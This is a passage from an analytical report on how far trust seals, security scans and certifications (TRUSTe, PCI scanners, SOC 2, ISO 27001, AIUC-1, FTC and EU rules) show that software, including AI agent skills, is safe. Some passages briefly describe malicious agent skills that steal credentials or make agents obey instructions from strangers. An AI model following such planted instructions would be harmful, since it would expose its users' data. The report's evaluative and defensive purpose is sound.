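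BBBOnLine's stricter review was also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants. Its reliability seal involved less scrutiny and had some 50,000 members, whom Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members. TRUSTe had a weaker review than BBBOnLine's privacy seal, but Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) called TRUSTe the last high-profile general privacy seal still operating.

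### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's study soon after he released it. It described its certification process as rigorous, writing that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and argued that SiteAdvisor's ratings were sometimes too harsh. It also said it had expelled a company called Gratis Internet in response to complaints.

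TRUSTe's 12% refusal rate is weak evidence that its seal was informative, because a reviewer who refused 12% of applicants at random would have the same rate. Refusals make a seal more informative only if the refused sites were worse than the accepted ones, and TRUSTe published no figures on that.

Edelman named four certified sites as examples. TRUSTe replied that two of them, Direct Revenue and MaxMoolah, had left the program, and that a database error had put a third on its list. The fourth, Webhancer, was still certified and would have to submit its software to a new program. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that MaxMoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least 8, and that TRUSTe's public list had included some of the mistaken entries for 17 months or longer. In a comment under TRUSTe's reply, Carolyn Hodge, who appears to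 have worked there, wrote that some companies were no longer in the program because Edelman had pointed them out, which means TRUSTe's own monitoring had missed them.

TRUSTe's best argument was that its seal didn't cover what Edelman measured. He measured spam, adware and scams, while the seal concerned whether a site disclosed how it used personal data and gave people a choice. MaxMoolah's privacy policy allowed it to share email addresses, and a single address given to the site received 485 messages in a week. A site like that could keep every promise in its policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman thought most people took the seal to mean that a site would treat its visitors well. His figures show that it was a poor guide to that, though not that 5.4% of members broke TRUSTe's rules. Similarly, finding no malicious code in an agent component doesn't show that the component is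 safe.

A later study came closer to the seal's own subject. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, examined the short machine-readable privacy statements that websites sent to browsers, which Internet Explorer used in deciding whether to block a site's cookies. They found errors on 11,176 of 33,139 sites, including 134 that TRUSTe had certified. TRUSTe opened an investigation. It explained that it had sites attest for themselves that these statements matched their main privacy policies, according to *TRUSTe's response to CMU's findings*. The seal thus relied on the publisher's word even for some claims about privacy. (The US Federal Trade Commission later brought a case against TRUSTe over yearly reviews it had not carried out.)

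### Seals based on security scans

Other seals were based on a more specific check, in which a security company regularly scanned the site for vulnerabilities and sometimes for malware. Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues (2014) studied ten providers of these seals in *Clubbing Seals* and found 8,302 websites that used them. The providers charged between $84 and $2,388 a year. The researchers ran three tests.

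The first test compared 2,238 sites that had a seal with similar sites that didn't. The sites in each pair were in the same category and within ten places of each other in a popularity ranking. The researchers checked them for nine outward signs of good or bad security practice, such as settings that make login cookies harder to steal. The two groups differed significantly on only three signs. Sites without seals did better on two, and sites with seals did better on one. A site can lack these protections and still have no flaw that an attacker could use, so the test measures general care more than actual safety.

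For the second test, the researchers asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to try to break in, and nine agreed. They spent at most one working day on each and found severe vulnerabilities in seven. The sample was small, sites that volunteer may be unusual, and the researchers did not attack any sites without seals for comparison. But six of the nine had flaws that the researchers considered easy to find and that the seal providers had missed.

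The third test resembles the tests of skill scanners. The researchers built an online shop with twelve known flaws and had eight of the providers scan it. The best provider found 5 of the 11 flaws that its service covered, and two providers found none. Together they made 22 of a possible 92 detections, or 24%. All eight missed the same four flaws, so a shop could display all eight seals and still have those flaws. Three general-purpose vulnerability scanners each found 5 or 6 of the 11, matching or slightly beating the best seal provider.

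Part of the reason may be that the scanned sites pay for the seals. A security tester can sort through a long list of false alarms, but a customer who loses a seal because of one will be angry. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest that providers may set their scanners to avoid false alarms, and therefore miss more real flaws. ClawHub's rule engine shows the same pattern even though no fees are involved. It raised no false alarms but missed most malicious skills.

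Visitors also could not tell when a site had failed a scan. At seven of the ten providers, the seal disappeared if the site did not fix a flaw in time, so the page looked like one that had never had a seal. At the other three, the seal stayed visible.

### Compulsory scans for online shops

Websites could choose whether to buy these seals, but online shops that handle card payments must meet the card industry's Data Security Standard because their banks require it. Among other things, a shop must pass a remote security scan every three months. An industry council approves the scanning companies, but the shop picks one and pays it.

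In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested six scanning services, four of them approved. They built an online shop with 35 flaws, of which 29 were detectable from outside and 26 should have made it fail. They ordered a scan from each service, fixed only what the service told them to fix, and repeated this until it certified the shop.

| Service | Approved | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified | Of those, flaws the service had found |
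|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they used the same scanning system, although one cost six times as much as the other. The two services without approval left the most flaws, but six is too small a sample to show that approval makes a difference.

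The last column of the table shows flaws that a service reported and then let pass. All six services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet. Under the council's guidelines that is an automatic failure, yet only two made the researchers fix it. Skill scanners that use a language model often fail in the same way, because they find the harmful behaviour but rate it too low to block the skill. In both cases, better detection would not help unless the rule for failing also changed.

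Rahaman and colleagues then ran a light scan of 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed their required scans but could not confirm it. The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on code loaded from elsewhere, which an attacker would need some effort to exploit. A more serious flaw, sending sensitive information over unencrypted connections, affected 14% of the sites, and none of the six services had detected it in the test shop.

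When scanning is compulsory, every shop needs a certificate, not just the kind of site that would have chosen to get one. But a shop that wants only the certificate has a reason to choose a lenient scanner, and a strict scanner risks losing customers. The council tries to counter this by testing scanners before it approves them, changing the tests so that scanners can't prepare, and warning or removing scanners after complaints.

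Remote scans also cover little of the standard. The most comprehensive self-assessment questionnaire for shops has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31. Most shops are too small to need an outside audit, so for the other questions the certificate depends on their honesty and competence.

### Which of these conditions apply to agent components?

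ClawHub is more like the card industry than like TRUSTe because it scans every skill, so dishonest publishers cannot be over-represented among those who seek the label. A pass on such a marketplace may be weak evidence that a skill is safe, but it is unlikely to be a bad sign, as TRUSTe's seal was, unless most attackers test their skills against the scanner first.

Scanning every skill does not make the scans better at catching malicious ones. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that ClawHub's scans had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them, much as TRUSTe dropped members that Edelman had named.

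Publishers generally pay nothing for these scans and don't choose the scanner, which removes the strongest incentive for leniency. A weaker incentive probably remains, because a marketplace that wrongly blocks many skills will annoy publishers and have less to offer users. Free scans also let an attacker keep uploading new versions at no charge until one passes, whereas TRUSTe charged for each application.

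Some publishers can still choose to list a skill on a marketplace that runs no scanner, such as SkillsMP. If a marketplace began to sell an optional "verified" or "certified" badge, the publishers with the most to gain would be those whom users did not already trust, so the badge's reliability would depend on the quality of the review.

Daily rescans let a marketplace withdraw a label much faster than TRUSTe did. But users may be even slower than web shoppers were to learn whether a label is reliable, because someone whose password is stolen can rarely trace the theft to one skill among thirty. When a marketplace changes its checks, as ClawHub has repeatedly, its label keeps the reputation it earned under the old ones, whether the new ones are better or worse.

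Most websites did not have TRUSTe's seal, so Edelman could compare sites with and without it and show that the seal was a bad sign. A marketplace that scans everything has no unscanned group for comparison. It can still use Van Goethem and Rahaman's method and regularly submit test components with known problems to see how many pass.

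## What does it establish that a company or product is certified?

A certificate is evidence that an assessor judged something to meet a standard at the time of the assessment. For SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the certificates that software companies advertise most, the assessor examines how a company manages security and does not inspect every version of its software. LiteLLM, a widely used AI tool, was advertising both in March 2026 when attackers published versions of it that stole passwords and access keys. It announced a new SOC 2 report in September, and another malicious version was published in October.

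### What the assessor examines

SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm on a company's controls, the measures that protect its systems, such as requiring a second person to approve each change to the code. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a past period, often three to twelve months.

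The scope of an audit can be narrow. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers only the design of security controls for one system, the Production Inspect Action Platform, as of 1 August 2025. The report is not evidence that staff followed those controls afterwards. METR's own managers wrote the sections that describe the system and make a formal assertion about it, and the auditor's opinion is a separate section.

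"SOC 2 certified" is a loose phrase, because the auditor gives an opinion, not a certificate. The opinion can include reservations, and a Type 2 report lists any tests that a control failed. A customer has to read the report to find these reservations and failures.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for a company's security management system, the process the company uses to identify risks, choose measures against them and check that the measures work. An outside certification body audits the system and issues a certificate, usually valid for three years with a shorter audit each year. The company decides which offices, teams and services the certificate covers, so a certified company can have products that the certificate does not cover.

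Common Criteria is a standard for products. The manufacturer writes or adopts a "security target", a document that lists the threats a product should resist and the conditions in which people will use it. A licensed laboratory tests one version of the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate. Higher assurance levels mean a more thorough examination, but not necessarily protection against more threats. Windows 2000 received a certificate in 2002 against requirements written on the assumption that users were well managed and had no hostile intent, which isn't true of a computer on the open internet.

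Signed provenance involves no assessor. When a company builds a release, its build system can sign a record of the source code and process used. Like NVIDIA's signatures on its skills, this record can prove only where the release came from and that it has not been altered since it was signed.

| | What it covers | When | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of controls for a named system | One date | Whether staff follow the controls |
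| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of those controls | A past period | Later failures, and product flaws that no control addresses |
| ISO 27001 | The security management system, within a scope the company sets | Usually three years, with yearly audits | Whether a particular product is secure |
| Common Criteria | One product version, against its security target | The version tested | Other versions, and threats outside the target |
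| Signed provenance | The origin of one build | The moment of the build | Whether the code is harmful |

### The malicious releases of March 2026

LiteLLM gives developers a single way to reach more than 100 AI models and has a gateway that connects agents to MCP servers. TechInformed reported that download statistics on 31 March 2026 showed nearly 3.5 million downloads of LiteLLM in a day from the Python registry PyPI. The company's enterprise page described it as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified.

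A week earlier, attackers had published two malicious versions on PyPI. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), wrote that the first was published at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and that the two were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The code collected database passwords and cloud account keys and sent them to an outside address. The attack was discovered quickly because a bug in the malware caused a crash.

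The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. On 19 March, someone had used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy. LiteLLM said the damage spread because it had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version (a precaution Anthropic recommends for skills), had kept its release credentials where software in the release process could read them, and had shared one build environment between different jobs.

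### Were LiteLLM's audits sound?

According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve, a startup selling software that helps companies prepare for audits, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. By then, an anonymous writer who worked for one of Delve's customers had already accused Delve of fraud.

DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that Delve supplied customers with ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver also described a public "trust page" that presented a company as fully secure before it had done any of the work. The page listed a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, although the company had received only an automated scan.

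IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarised two further allegations, that conclusions existed before the audit period had ended and that reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence. If the first is true, those reports could not have been genuine Type 2 reports, because nobody can know whether controls worked throughout a period before it ends.

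Delve denied the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that Delve is a software platform that doesn't issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. According to the response, Delve's board minutes and policies were templates for customers to correct, and reports looked alike because customers adopted the same standard controls. On 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

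Some of the evidence fits both accounts. Delve says that customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This can be proper, because managers write parts of any SOC 2 report, as METR's did. It would be improper if the draft already contained the auditor's test results or opinion, because the auditor must be independent of the company and of whoever set up its controls. Similar wording across reports also fits both accounts, so it is weak evidence. Identical test results for companies with very different systems would be much harder to explain. The auditors' working papers, with the dates and results of their tests, could settle most of this.

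The price that DeepDelver's company paid gives some grounds for doubt. DeepDelver reported that Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. A low price does not prove that nobody did the work, but a buyer could have asked who was doing it.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported on 9 April that Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory. Delve's founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" and described the removal as a parting of ways. Y Combinator's decision doesn't establish that Delve committed fraud. Even if the accusations are true of many Delve customers, they don't establish what LiteLLM's auditors tested.

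### Would a sound audit have covered the release?

An honest SOC 2 audit probably would not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM, though it might have made the attack harder. The auditor could have looked at all three of the weaknesses that LiteLLM named. One SOC 2 criterion covers how a company manages its suppliers, which could include a scanner that updates itself inside the release process. Others cover who can reach important credentials and how the company controls changes. An auditor who asked where LiteLLM kept its release credentials might have recommended moving them.

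Certification criteria are general, and the company chooses the controls that meet them. A company could follow a policy of reviewing its suppliers every year and still install a malicious update from one of them on the day of its review. Auditors also work from samples. If a company had 25 security incidents in a year and the auditor examined five at random, each incident would have a 20% chance of being examined.

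The two malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI for less than an hour, so no SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit would have inspected them. At that week's download rate, LiteLLM would be downloaded nearly 97,000 times in 40 minutes, although many of those downloads would have been of older versions. Unlike an annual audit, a fast check of each new file before installation might protect people who install software during those 40 minutes.

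A Common Criteria certificate, by contrast, covers a specific product version. Neither malicious version would have carried one, so a user who insisted on the certified version would have been safe from this attack. But that user would also have gone without many security fixes, because evaluations commonly take months and LiteLLM went from version 1.82 in March to version 1.107 in October, which is 25 numbered versions in 30 weeks.

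After the attack, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit its gateway and also dealt with reports from independent researchers. In April it announced fixes for the flaws they found, including a critical one that let people bypass the login in installations with a certain optional setting. LiteLLM had advertised two security certifications. Neither requires an auditor to look for mistakes in a product's code, so the flaw does not mean that the certifications were false.

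### A second malicious release, this time signed

On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek both certifications again with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. On 8 September, LiteLLM published *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, which says that an independent auditor validated the work but doesn't name the auditor or give the period the report covers.

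By late November, LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* page listed the SOC 2 report but did not mention ISO 27001 certification. The page does say that LiteLLM has a security management system. A company can run such a system without a certificate, but a customer then has only the company's word for it.

LiteLLM also rebuilt its release process and began adding signed provenance, which it said would let users confirm "that a release came from us" and prevent anyone from quietly altering a release after publication. The company hoped users could then be confident that releases were "safe and from us". Provenance supports the claim about origin but not the claim about safety.

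The difference mattered on 21 October, when, according to LiteLLM, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. Anyone who checked the signature would have correctly confirmed that the file came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but the attacker had taken control of the process that produced the signature.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traced the attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to reach the tool and found an access token there that gave control of all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within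 four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying out stolen logins.

The exposed key still worked when LiteLLM announced its new SOC 2 report in September. The October attack therefore shows that a company can pass a new audit while a serious weakness is open, even without Delve's involvement. It is not evidence that the audit was unsound, because an auditor might reasonably have missed the key. The May mistake could have fallen outside the audit period or the auditor's sample, or staff might have recorded it as an incident they had noticed and closed.

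Signatures still help when an attacker steals only the password for uploading to PyPI. If the attacker publishes a file built elsewhere, it will lack a valid provenance record, and a user's software could reject it. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, in which the build system proves its identity for each release. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who controls the build system can still get a malicious release signed.

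### Certified terminals that leaked PINs

Products that pass a laboratory evaluation can fail too. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined two models of the terminals on which British shoppers typed their card PINs. Both had passed the evaluations the card industry required. They found that a criminal with simple equipment could record card details and PINs from either model. The manufacturers had protected individual parts of each terminal against tampering but left the path between the card and those parts exposed.

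The banks' trade body described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, which readers could easily take to mean certified. A full certificate would have required a national body to review the laboratory's work and publish a report. The evaluation reports for these terminals stayed secret, so outsiders could not see what the laboratory had tested.

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) examines the causes and traces the card industry's standards back to the Ware Report, a 1970 report on the security of US defence computers. A defence ministry that buys a computer suffers if the computer proves insecure, so it wants a strict evaluation. The manufacturer of a payment terminal typically chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates it, but shops buy the terminals, and cardholders, who have no say in the evaluation, can bear part of the loss from fraud.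 A strict laboratory may therefore lose business, as a strict website scanner might.

These roles are divided in a similar way for agent components. A marketplace chooses the scanner, and the user whose passwords a skill steals bears most of the loss. Publishing the test report would not change who bears that loss, but it would let researchers find gaps before criminals do.

### Do certified organisations suffer fewer attacks?

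The best-known figure in favour of certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme. The scheme requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over who has access, and defences against malware. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews an organisation's answers to a questionnaire. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's computers. Both certificates last a year.

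The UK government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Such a large difference deserves attention, especially since the scheme is cheap and its requirements are simple.

Part of the gap must come from which organisations apply. An organisation that seeks a security certificate probably cares more about security than one that does not, and would have had fewer incidents anyway. As a rough calculation, if the certificate did nothing, all certified organisations were careful, and half of the uncertified ones were equally careful, the careless half would have to make 24 times as many claims as the careful organisations to produce the whole 92% gap.

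A ratio of 24 seems too high. If careless organisations made five times as many claims as careful ones, differences in who applies would alone produce a gap of 67%. The protections would still have to cut the remaining claims by about three quarters to reach 92%. These ratios are invented, but they suggest that selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Small UK organisations that certify can receive cyber insurance automatically, while others have to buy it. Those that buy it may do so because they expect to need it, and those that get it with a certificate may not claim because they forget they have it. Either would widen the gap in claims between the two groups without making anyone safer. Following the same organisations before and after certification would give better evidence, as would studying suppliers that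 certified only because a government contract required it.

Even if the protections cause the whole difference, the figure concerns attacks on the certified organisation, while someone who installs its software wants to know about attacks on its customers. These attacks overlap, because attackers who break into a software company can tamper with its releases, as they did at LiteLLM. But a publisher with excellent firewalls can still write a skill that follows instructions from strangers, and a dishonest publisher can put all five protections in place.

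### Certificates for AI agents

Some newer schemes, such as ISO 42001 (2023), deal with AI directly. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages the development and use of AI, just as ISO 27001 covers how it manages security, so it has the same limits when used as evidence about a particular product.

AIUC-1 comes closer to what a user needs to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup, introduced this standard for AI agents in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An accredited auditor reviews a company's policies and safeguards, and outside testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful or false answers, or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, and under the 2025 requirements the company had to have the technical tests repeated at least every three months.

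Testing how the agent behaves is a real improvement over reviewing its maker's paperwork, and quarterly tests would catch some changes that an annual audit misses. But a product that changed as often as LiteLLM did in 2026 would go through about 11 numbered versions in the three months between tests.

The certificate also covers the agent as its maker submitted it. A user who adds 30 skills to that agent has a combination that nobody tested. The certificate might still be useful if the tests showed that the agent resists malicious instructions from whatever it reads, since that would limit the harm a bad skill could do. To judge this, the user would need to know which attacks the testers tried and what share succeeded. A certificate alone doesn't include this information, so its usefulness depends largely on whether the agent's maker shares the test results.

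The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents. If it or its partners have to pay when a certified agent causes a loss, they have a reason to keep the standard strict that TRUSTe lacked. But this incentive applies only to losses the policy covers. An insurer that covers the agent's maker against lawsuits might pay nothing to a user who lost data through a skill that someone else wrote.

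## When is a security claim unlawful?

In the United States, a company's security claim is unlawful if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, or if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied this rule to website seals, a detector of AI-written text and a weapons scanner. None of these cases involved a marketplace for agent components, so applying them to one is an argument by analogy. The European Union has a similar rule on misleading claims, and from December 2027 it will require the CE marking on much of the software sold there.

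### The American test

The FTC (1983) set out three conditions for deception in a policy statement and later restated them (FTC, 2016). The first is that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. It judges the overall impression, including names and pictures, so a green tick can count as a claim even without words.

The second condition is that the claim would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A baker can sell "Danish pastry" even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark, but misleading a "significant minority" is enough to meet the condition. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Gen appears to use "SAFE" to mean that a skill's powers fit its stated purpose, a meaning few readers would guess. In the padlock survey, 51% of people thought the icon meant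 that it was safe to enter data. If a similar share misread "SAFE", Gen would struggle to argue that their reading was unreasonable.

Whether a claim is unlawful also depends on its audience. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so a scanner company could probably use narrower terms in a report for security engineers than on a marketplace open to everyone.

The third condition is that the claim is "material", meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, so the issuer of a "safe" label could not easily argue that the label was immaterial.

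The FTC (1984) also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it. For less specific claims, the evidence required depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider reasonable. Evidence gathered after the claim is made does not excuse the company, though it may persuade the FTC not to bring a case.

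An issuer probably couldn't avoid these rules by calling its verdict an opinion. The FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because consumers rely on it as one.

### Seals with little behind them

ControlScan began selling website seals in about 2005. Visitors who clicked on its "Business Background Reviewed" seal read that their personal information was safe with the site. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief*, ControlScan had in many cases checked only the client company's address, ownership and domain registration. The MCP Registry also checks who controls a domain, but it doesn't present this as evidence that a server is safe.

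If ControlScan found a possible severe vulnerability on a website, it refused the site its "Verified Secure" seal and offered a "Registered Member" seal instead. This seal showed a prize ribbon, and visitors who clicked on it read that the site was working towards the card industry's security standard. ControlScan let sites keep the seal indefinitely without checking whether they were working towards the standard. Its privacy seals also required little. A site could get "Privacy Protected" by posting a privacy policy, and sites that had not posted one could get "Privacy Reviewed".

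ControlScan's seals all showed the current date, usually beside the word "verified", but the company scanned some of the sites only once a week and never rechecked others. The FTC treated the date as a claim of daily review. A marketplace that shows the current date beside a badge would likewise need to check the component every day. Daily rescans like those ClawHub announced in February would support that date, but a single scan at upload would not.

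The FTC objected to the date on the "Verified Secure" seal but not to the quality of the weekly scan behind it, and websites could keep displaying the seal. The case therefore did not settle whether a seal is deceptive when the scan takes place but misses most flaws. Van Goethem and colleagues later tested seal providers and found that the providers' scans missed most flaws.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, alleged that TRUSTe had promised to review certified companies every year but skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC did not allege that the companies themselves were untrustworthy.

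TRUSTe had made the promise in its program requirements, which visitors could reach from the page its seal linked to. Few shoppers would have read them, but the FTC still treated the promise as a claim to consumers. A marketplace could face the same charge if it stopped doing the daily rescans its documentation promised.

SmartClick sold the third seal, "Doctor Trusted", to 800 websites for $99.95 plus $39.95 a month. Its certificate stated that an independent doctor had carefully evaluated a website and its products and found the site "trustworthy and safe for purchases". The FTC alleged that doctors had checked little more than whether the site listed a returns policy, a phone number and an address, and claimed to use encryption. They didn't check whether the site honoured the policy or encrypted anything, and they didn't examine the evidence for its health claims.

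Unlike some of ControlScan's customers, these sites had received a review, but the reviewers had not used the medical expertise that the seal advertised. The FTC sued even though the certificate limited its verdict to "the time of the review". A component scanner would have a similar problem if it accepted a publisher's own description of a skill but its label implied that someone had tested how the skill behaves.

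### Claims about accuracy

Workado sold a tool that it advertised as more than 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) that the company had no reliable evidence for this figure. According to the complaint, the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing accurately, but Workado's customers submitted marketing text. In testing, its accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text was about 53%, and the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau compared the tool to a coin toss.

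A company could easily make the same mistake with a skill scanner. Skill-vetter caught 93% of malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' main test but only 29% in a dataset they had not used before. A company that advertised 93% as the scanner's accuracy on malicious skills in general would be claiming more than the test showed. It could accurately say that the scanner caught "93% of the malicious skills in this test", provided that it named the test and the model.

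The case closest to component scanning concerns Evolv, whose weapons scanners are used at the entrances to schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised that its system would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the system's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

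The order against Evolv restricts claims about detecting weapons, claims about ignoring harmless items, and claims about doing both at once. The last category matters because a company can have evidence for each error rate without achieving both together. In Yang and colleagues' tests, for example, SkillSpector had its best recall with one language model and its lowest false alarm rate with another. An advertisement that quoted both figures together would imply performance that SkillSpector didn't achieve with either model.

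The order also defines the evidence Evolv needs. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the tests objectively, and their profession must generally accept the methods as reliable. Skill scanners have no such agreed test yet. Two teams measured the recall of Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, and got 36% and 91%. A company that published only the higher figure could cite a real study, but it would have trouble showing that the figure reflects the scanner's performance on a marketplace.

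### What the orders forbid

All five companies settled. The table draws on the FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* for ControlScan and *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) for Evolv, and on its accounts of the orders against TRUSTe (FTC, 2015), SmartClick (FTC) and Workado (FTC).

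| Company | What the order forbids | Money |
|---|---|---|
| ControlScan | Misrepresenting how anyone has verified a company's privacy or security protections, or how often | $750,000 judgment, suspended because the company could not pay |
| TRUSTe | Misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programs, or giving others the means to do so | $200,000 |
| SmartClick | Misrepresenting the expertise behind an evaluation, how often it evaluates products, or whether its websites are independent | $603,588 judgment, partly suspended on payment of $35,000 |
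| Workado | Making claims about how well its AI-content detectors work without reliable evidence at the time | None |
| Evolv | Making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without reliable evidence, or helping others to make them | None, but some schools could cancel their contracts |

ControlScan's founder separately gave up $102,000, according to the FTC. The order as first proposed for Workado also required the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. A marketplace could adopt that practice voluntarily.

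Because the companies settled, no court decided whether their claims were deceptive. ControlScan did not admit the allegations, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied them. Each order binds only the company and those who act with it, but the law behind it also applies to others.

The payments were small. TRUSTe paid less than $200 for each review it had skipped, while it charged some customers thousands of dollars a year. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could no longer use the legal provision behind the ControlScan and SmartClick judgments to obtain money. A first offence may therefore bring an issuer little more than legal fees and bad publicity. A company that breaks an FTC order faces much larger penalties, which were up to $53,088 per violation when the FTC announced the Workado case.

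### Trust marks in Europe

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) has a general rule much like the American one. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A claim can be misleading even if every stated fact is correct, because the rule also covers overall presentation.

The directive also bans some practices outright. Its list of *Commercial Practices Which Are in All Circumstances Considered Unfair* includes displaying a trust mark or quality mark "without having obtained the necessary authorisation". An authority doesn't have to show that the mark misled anyone. If a publisher put a scanner company's badge on its own website without permission, the ban would apply even if the skill was harmless.

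The ban is much less useful against a badge whose issuer checks too little. A marketplace that invents a "verified" badge can authorise itself to display it. Anyone challenging the badge would have to use the general rule and show that consumers were likely to misunderstand the badge. The directive protects consumers, so a company that buys a component for its business may have to rely on other laws.

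EU law is now stricter about environmental labels. In the version of the directive dated 27 September 2026, the European Union (2026) defines a "sustainability label" as a voluntary mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. A trader may display one only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme with independent monitoring. A security badge almost certainly falls outside this definition, so a marketplace can still award itself one without meeting either condition, subject to the general rule.

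### What the CE marking will mean for software

The CE marking, familiar from toys and electrical goods, is a manufacturer's own declaration that a product meets the EU laws that require the mark. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, extends it to the security of software and connected devices. Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The main requirements, including the marking, apply from 11 December 2027, so a CE mark on a product today normally refers to other laws.

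To use the mark, a software manufacturer will have to assess the product's security risks, meet the Act's requirements, document how it did so and sign a declaration. The requirements include releasing the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, giving it secure default settings and fixing vulnerabilities during a support period, usually at least five years. The manufacturer can put the mark on the declaration or on the website that accompanies the software.

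Manufacturers of most products can do the whole assessment themselves, so the mark will not usually mean that an outside laboratory tested the software. Certain "important" and "critical" products face stricter rules and may need an outside assessor. The "important" group includes software that searches for malware, so a company that sells a component scanner might face a stricter assessment than the publishers whose components it scans.

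The CE mark will not establish that a component's author is honest, because a malicious publisher could apply it illegally and users would see the same two letters. It also covers only vulnerabilities known when the manufacturer releases the product. A CE mark on LiteLLM's website would have looked the same before and after attackers published malicious versions of the software.

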